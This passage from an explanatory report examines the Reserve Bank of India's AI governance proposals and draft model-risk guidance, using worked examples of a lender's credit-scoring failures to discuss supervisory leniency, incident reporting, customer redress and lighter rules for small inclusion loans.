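| Human checks of outputs | 1% as an example | Periodic; no percentage |
| Fallback | Continuity plans and drills | Continuity plans; no drills specified |
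| Independent scrutiny | Independent product evaluation; outside audits for high-risk or complex uses | Independent validation of every model; internal audit |
| Sector repository and toolkit | Both | Neither |

EconoTimes' account of the final guidance matches the draft on scope, yearly review of risk tiers, approval of high-risk models, independent validation and human override. The account does not mention red teaming or inventories.

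The biggest difference for the NBFC is that the board's risk committee would approve the scoring model itself under the draft guidance, whereas the FREE-AI committee wanted the board to approve a policy. Directors would find it harder to say they knew nothing about the model, though many may lack the expertise to question it. The draft also removes the awkward timetable by putting the risk tiers and the inventory in the same board-approved framework.

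The draft is more demanding if the lender buys its model. The contract should give the lender enough documentation to do its own validation, and give both the lender and its supervisor audit rights. If the supplier discloses too little, the lender should consider limiting its use of the model. The draft also calls for the board's risk committee to oversee every outside model more closely, whatever its risk tier. At a small cooperative bank that buys all its models, the committee could spend much of its time on tools that pose little risk.

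The Data Security Council of India (DSCI), which the FREE-AI committee had consulted, welcomed the June draft. DSCI's *Brief on RBI's Draft Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the AI provisions as the most critical part of the draft.

The draft includes a kill switch among the ways for people to override or stop AI, but sets no time limit. Business Today's *RBI wants banks to have an AI 'kill switch'* (2026) reports a stricter rule, that no AI model should operate unless the bank can shut it down immediately. The committee did want firms to be able to stop a system "instantly". In either version, switching off the credit model helps applicants only if the fallback works.

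The RBI published a separate draft on data governance in July 2026. Firms would need a board-level data governance committee and a "single source of truth" for data elements, according to *RBI's New Data Governance Rules for Banks, NBFCs* (2026). If the NBFC's lending and collections teams hold different incomes for the same borrower, the model should use the agreed one. Business Today's *RBI wants banks to appoint data owners, data stewards, data custodians* (2026) reports that firms would also appoint people to these three roles. Usually, owners answer for a dataset, stewards look after its quality and custodians keep it secure. The draft defines responsibilities more specifically than Recommendation 15 and also covers data that isn't used for AI. The RBI invited comments until 17 August.

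### Do rules for models fit AI agents?

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, using other software. Suppose the NBFC's agent uses one model to read payslips, the scoring model to rate applicants and a payment system to send the money. The first model misreads a monthly income of ₹12,000 as ₹120,000. The scoring model works as it should but uses the wrong figure, and the agent pays out a loan the borrower cannot afford. Both models could have passed validation, since the payslip reader may make such mistakes only rarely. A lender that validates one model at a time may never test what happens when the agent combines them.

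The June draft partly meets this objection. Its definition of a model is broad enough for the lender to treat the whole agent as one model and test it from reading the payslip to paying out the loan. Under the draft, the inventory should also show how models depend on each other, and the lender should consider greater autonomy when assigning a risk tier. But the draft does not mention agents, so the lender would have to decide for itself to test the whole chain. The lender would also set its own threshold for a material change, so it could decide that giving the agent access to a new tool does not require fresh validation. The committee's advice to define which tasks AI can do alone is more directly useful here.

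The final guidance does not seem to close the gap. EconoTimes's account of it mentions no provision on agents, and the RBI has left any further AI requirements for later.

Customers' own AI agents raise a different problem. Prokerala's *Protect customers in era of agentic AI, RBI Dy Governor urges banks* (2026) reports that Deputy Governor Swaminathan J., in a speech the RBI published on 7 December, asked how a bank's monitoring system could recognise a transaction that an agent made with the customer's legitimate credentials but that the customer never intended. Better model validation at the bank would not solve this, because the guidance covers the models a firm uses, and this agent belongs to the customer. A solution would probably have to come from the rules on how customers authorise payments.

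## When AI makes a mistake: leniency, incident reports and customers

A bank can follow all the controls the FREE-AI committee proposed and still run a model that harms people. For such cases, the committee recommended what it called a tolerant supervisory stance (Recommendation 8). If the bank had proper safeguards, a first failure should not automatically bring full supervisory action, and the bank should have a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem.

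The recommendation's title, "AI Liability Framework", is misleading because the leniency covers only the regulator's action against the bank. The bank would still have to compensate customers for any loss, even after a first failure.

### Why a first failure might deserve leniency

Legal liability is usually all or nothing, in that whoever caused the harm is responsible. The committee thought this approach suits AI poorly because AI systems are probabilistic and often give different outputs for the same input.

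Even an accurate model will get some cases wrong, which is a good reason not to punish a bank for individual errors. If a model correctly gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 95% chance of repaying, about 50 will still default. But some of the borrowers a loan officer approves will default too, and supervisors have never needed a special rule to tolerate that. The argument for leniency is much weaker when a model turns away a whole group because of faulty data. Most credit-scoring models also give the same applicant the same score every time.

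The committee's other argument, about incentives, seems stronger. If regulators punish every mistake, developers may restrict AI so much that it is hardly useful. A lender might also hide its failures, or keep an old model that refuses loans to too many people, since refusals rarely get the lender into trouble.

To qualify, a firm would need to have followed "prescribed safeguards". The committee's examples are incident reporting, root cause analysis, regular red teaming, independent audits and transparency. Most firms would not have met this standard in early 2025, since few of the AI users in the RBI survey ran regular audits. A firm would lose the leniency if it repeated breaches, was grossly negligent or failed to fix a problem it had identified.

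### When the same fault returns

Suppose the NBFC from the previous section uses a supplier's software to estimate applicants' incomes from their bank statements. The software misclassifies weekly wages as irregular income, and over two months the credit model wrongly refuses 400 people. The lender learns of the problem from complaints. It reports the failure, traces the cause, compensates the applicants and installs a corrected version. Since it also runs regular audits and red teaming, it would probably qualify for the tolerant stance.

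Six months later, the supplier's next update brings the fault back, and the model rejects another 150 weekly-paid applicants. The committee did not specify what the supervisor should count, so it is unclear whether this still qualifies as a first failure.

| Failures counted per | Is the second failure a repeat? | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | Yes | A bank with many models soon uses up its leniency |
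| Model | Not if the lender has replaced its credit model since | A firm could start afresh by replacing or renaming a model |
| Supplier | Yes | A firm could lose its leniency over another firm's failure |
| Cause | Yes | Firms may define each cause narrowly |

The choice matters a lot for large banks. If a bank runs 50 models, and each independently has a 2% chance of a serious failure in a given year, the chance of at least one failure that year is:

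1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

Counting per firm would probably use up the bank's leniency within the first year, while counting per model would let it claim 50 first failures. Counting by cause seems closest to the committee's aim of giving firms time to correct a problem. It also fits a remark by Deputy Governor Swaminathan J. about complaints in general. Outlook Money's *Cybersecurity and AI risks are redefining banking supervision, says RBI Deputy Governor* reports that he said supervisors should observe whether banks address the causes of recurring problems.

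The committee was inconsistent about when a failed repair ends the leniency. Under the recommendation, failing to fix an identified issue is enough, while the explanatory text says full supervisory action follows if the firm "repeatedly fails" to address such issues. The NBFC fixed the fault, but its supplier's update undid the fix. A supervisor could still ask why the NBFC had not tested the update, since the committee wanted red teaming before major updates.

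The committee also did not say how supervisors should treat a serious first failure. It excluded gross negligence from leniency, but a careful firm can also cause great harm. It mentioned severity only when discussing penalties for firms that keep failing. The word "automatically" leaves supervisors free to act on a first failure, but firms would not know when to expect action.

This matters more for AI than for human decisions. In an April 2026 lecture, Swaminathan said that a flawed model could affect decisions across millions of customers, whereas human decisions had concentrated the risk in fewer accounts, according to Informist's *RBI Swaminathan flags opportunities risks of AI use in finance*. A loan officer's first mistake is usually small, but a model's may be its largest because it can go on for months before anyone notices. A rule that forgives first failures therefore needs some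 limit on their size.

### What is a refused loan worth?

The lender also has to work out what it owes the 400 applicants, and the committee offered no method. Suppose one of them wanted ₹50,000 for a year at 18% interest and borrowed it from a moneylender at 36% instead. If both loans called for a single repayment at the end of the year, the extra cost would be:

₹50,000 × (36% − 18%) = ₹9,000.

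Another applicant, a tailor, could not borrow elsewhere and did without a second sewing machine. The tailor may have lost more than ₹9,000 in income but would find it hard to prove. Some of the others lost nothing because they would have failed a later check anyway. A fixed payment to everyone, with the option of claiming more, would be quicker than 400 separate calculations.

The committee wrote that firms must remain liable for losses suffered by "customers", which may not cover people refused credit, since they may never have become customers. Wrongful refusal is one of the most likely harms from a credit model, so a rule based on Recommendation 8 would need to include applicants explicitly.

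### Reporting what went wrong

Only about a quarter of survey respondents in 2025 had formal processes for dealing with AI incidents or failures. Only 14% of AI users monitored their systems' performance in real time. In Recommendation 22, the committee asked regulators to create a dedicated system through which regulated entities and fintechs would report AI incidents. It attached a sample form, which the NBFC might fill in like this:

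| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Time of incident and of detection | Began 1 March, detected 28 April |
| Use case | Credit decisions |
| Model | In-house scoring model |
| Outside vendor | Yes, supplier of the income software |
| Description | Weekly-paid applicants refused; found through complaints |
| Affected stakeholders | External |
| Estimated impact | Moderate |
| Preliminary cause | Software read weekly wages as irregular income |
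| Immediate response | Model disabled, applicants notified |
| Status | Resolved |

The form also has spaces for a reference number and the submitting officer, but not for the number of people affected, the money lost or earlier incidents with the same cause. A regulator that received both of the NBFC's reports would have to connect them by reading the descriptions. The committee presented the form only as an indicative sample, so regulators could easily add these fields.

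Deciding what to report would be harder. The committee defined an AI incident as an event in which a system malfunctions or behaves unpredictably, possibly causing harm or violating safety, fairness or privacy, but it set no threshold for reporting. If 2% of the NBFC's 50,000 monthly decisions are wrong, there are 1,000 errors a month. Reporting each one would overwhelm the reporting system, but if all 1,000 affected people from one district, the regulator would want to know.

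It set no deadlines either. Firms should report as soon as possible, and the time limit could vary with an incident's severity and its implications for the wider system. In the example, almost two months passed before the lender noticed anything, so a deadline that ran from the first wrong refusal would have expired before then. A deadline that ran from detection would be fairer but would give firms less reason to look for problems.

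Regulators would then pool the reports, perhaps in an expanded version of the Reserve Bank Innovation Hub's repository on emerging technology. If five lenders each reported a few odd loan refusals and named the same supplier, the regulators could warn other lenders that use that supplier's software. The committee also wanted analysis of the incidents shared with forums where India's regulators coordinate.

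To encourage candour, the committee proposed that a report should not by itself lead to a penalty, provided the firm discloses everything and corrects the problem in time. This is hard to reconcile with Recommendation 8 when the fault returns. The NBFC can report it in good faith, but doing so would also reveal that the failure is a repeat, and the lender could lose its leniency. That gives it a good reason to report the first failure and hide the second. Regulators could reduce the temptation by treating concealment much more severely than a reported repeat.

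### The comparison with aviation

The committee wrote that aviation inspired its approach to prompt reporting, but it did not describe any aviation scheme. In the United States, pilots and other aviation workers can report safety problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system and removes identifying details from the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can penalise pilots, does not handle the reports.

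The FAA's advisory circular on the scheme sets conditions for waiving a penalty. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime or an accident. The person must have sent the report within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it, and the FAA must not have found another violation by that person in the previous five years. Even if it waives the penalty, the FAA can record the violation.

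The FAA counts violations per person over a fixed period, sets a deadline and excludes accidents, all points that the Indian committee left open. The American scheme also separates the body that collects reports from the one that punishes, whereas financial regulators would do both under the Indian proposal. The Innovation Hub could hold the reports, but it is an RBI subsidiary, so a bank might suspect that its supervisor could see them.

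Parts of the American scheme would not transfer easily. A pilot is one person, while a large bank may have dozens of models and thousands of staff, so a limit of one violation in five years would be very strict. Removing names also makes it harder to check that a particular lender has compensated its customers. India could have one confidential channel for near misses and another, with names, for failures that harm someone.

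### What customers would get

In Recommendation 18, the committee asked each firm for a board-approved consumer protection framework with accessible ways to complain, and for campaigns to teach customers about their rights. The more specific protections are in the explanatory text:

- Firms should tell customers explicitly whenever they are interacting with AI.
- Customers should be able to switch to a human representative when they want.
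- They should have an effective way to complain about AI decisions and to take problems to a human.
- AI services should use secure, verifiable channels, such as verified phone numbers and clearly labelled platforms.

The committee also wanted to stop firms from falsely claiming to use AI.

Access to a human helps only if that person can do something about the decision. If one of the weekly-paid applicants asks the NBFC for a human and the call-centre worker can see only the word "rejected", the applicant is no better off than with a chatbot. The worker would need to see why the model rejected the application and be able to send the case to someone who can reverse the decision. The committee did not say what powers the human should have, although it suggested elsewhere that banks should let customers contest AI decisions.

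To contest a decision, the applicant needs to know the reason. The sutra Understandable by Design requires only that the firm deploying the AI understand its outcomes. The NBFC could meet this standard with a technical report that the applicant never sees. If the NBFC told the applicant, "We could not confirm a regular income", the applicant could reply with wage slips, and the NBFC might discover the fault after the first few refusals instead of after 400.

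RBI officials have since gone further than the sutra. In *Winning in the AI Era*, an August speech to bankers, Governor Malhotra (2026) said that a small business turned down on an AI system's advice is "entitled to know why", and so is the regulator. He did not cite a rule creating this entitlement. Moneylife's *Don’t Let AI Turn Finance into a ‘Black Box’* reports that Swaminathan also said institutions must be able to explain loan rejections and account restrictions.

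The RBI's June 2026 draft guidance on model risk has a part on consumer protection and grievance redressal. DSCI (2026) describes it as including "mandatory customer disclosures when AI drives financial decisions". "Mandatory" is probably too strong a word for guidance. Telling customers that AI made a decision also doesn't explain why it refused them.

Under Recommendation 25, firms would describe their AI to the public in annual reports and on their websites, in a format set by regulators. The committee suggested that these disclosures cover governance, the areas where the firm uses AI, ethical guidelines, consumer protection and complaints. It did not list incidents, so the NBFC could make a full disclosure without mentioning the 400 refusals, except perhaps as part of a total for complaints.

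Raw totals would also mislead. A bank with 60 complaints about 50,000 AI decisions has fewer complaints than one with 300 about a million, but its complaint rate is four times as high, at 12 per 10,000 decisions rather than 3. Even the rates favour a bank that makes complaining difficult, so a useful format would also show how many complaints the bank upheld.

### Lighter rules for small loans

Only around 25% of Indian adults have formal access to institutional credit, according to a speech on the Reserve Bank of India's website. Malhotra said AI could use cash flows, tax filings and utility payments to assess people without that access at a fraction of the cost of manual underwriting.

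The committee thought that current expectations, particularly on validating AI models, could deter lenders from trying this. In Recommendation 7, it therefore asked regulators to lower compliance expectations for AI that widens financial inclusion, without compromising basic safeguards. It gave loans under ₹1 lakh (100,000 rupees) as an example and cited the RBI's simplified identity checks for basic bank accounts as a precedent.

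The cost argument is partly right, but it supports relief for small lenders more than for small loans. Suppose validating a model costs ₹20 lakh a year. For a lender making 2,000 small loans a year, that is ₹1,000 per loan, or 2% of a ₹50,000 loan. A lender making 100,000 such loans pays ₹20 per loan. A threshold based on loan size would give both lenders the same relief, although the second hardly needs it and could harm far more people with a bad model.

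Malhotra's version of proportionality is more promising. He contrasted a large bank running its own models with a small bank using a supplier's product, and did not mention loan size. If many small lenders buy the same product, sharing the work of validating it could cut their costs without reducing protection for borrowers.

The precedent is also imperfect because simpler identity checks mainly raise the risk that criminals will misuse an account, whereas a bad loan can leave a first-time borrower with a debt they cannot repay and a damaged credit record. A model may be least reliable for these borrowers because it has little data about them. The committee called for fair treatment, protection against predatory lending and hidden charges, and decisions explainable enough to rule out discrimination. But a lender can hardly show that it treats first-time borrowers fairly without validating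 its model on them, so regulators could more safely cut paperwork and reporting than testing.

The committee was inconsistent about how risky this lending is. In its executive summary, it described the lighter approach as one for "low-risk AI solutions", but elsewhere classed credit underwriting as high-risk. It also wrote that firms working on financial inclusion should innovate "without fear of regulatory/supervisory action". Taken literally, that is more generous than Recommendation 8, which requires safeguards and protects only first failures.

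### What RBI officials have said since

In his August speech, Malhotra said banks must answer for their own decisions and cannot excuse themselves to customers, auditors or the RBI by saying that the model decided. This is compatible with leniency, since a supervisor can hold a bank responsible without fining it, but he did not mention the tolerant stance. He asked banks to treat five things as immediate priorities: AI inventories, board-approved policies, the capacity to explain decisions, red teaming and human oversight. He did not include incident reports or annual disclosures in that list.

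Other officials and bankers have made arguments against much leniency, though not in response to the proposal. Editorji's *AI promises efficiency and inclusion but needs strong oversight* (2025) quotes Deputy Governor T. Rabi Sankar as saying that adding safeguards later "can be inadequate and even destabilizing". A second chance does less good if the first failure has already spread. C.S. Setty, chairman of the State Bank of India, has called for transaction limits, clearly defined permissions, audit trails and human oversight to prevent systemic risks, according to Business Standard's *AI errors could pose cascading risks to financial institutions* (2026). Transaction limits would make leniency easier to defend because they cap the damage from a first failure.

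Swaminathan discussed AI agents in the speech the RBI published on 7 December. Such agents raise the question of whether a customer who asks an AI assistant to analyse monthly spending has also authorised it to move money. Prokerala reports that he wanted institutions to establish what an agent may do, enforce those limits and let customers monitor, restrict or revoke its authority. He said institutions remain responsible for the consequences of tasks they delegate to technology.

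The committee's principle that the deploying firm is accountable is clear enough when the agent belongs to the bank. If the customer brought the agent, the bank did not deploy it, and the principle does not settle who bears the loss. A bank that let an agent exceed limits the customer had set would have a weak case. If the customer had set no limits, the outcome would be much less certain.

### Has the RBI adopted any of this?

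As of early December 2026, the RBI does not appear to have turned the tolerant stance, the AI incident system or the disclosure format into a rule. EconoTimes' account of the final model-risk guidance does not mention any of them, or a lighter track for small inclusion loans. In the guidance, the RBI does ask firms to consider a model's potential effects on consumers when they assign its risk level.

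The RBI's 2016 cybersecurity framework deals with incident reporting, and the committee suggested adding procedures for AI-related cyber incidents. Such rules could apply if an attacker tampered with the NBFC's model. But a supplier's update that misreads weekly wages is not a cyberattack, so the lender could probably fix it without telling the RBI. If the lender did report the fault, it would have no written assurance of lenient treatment.
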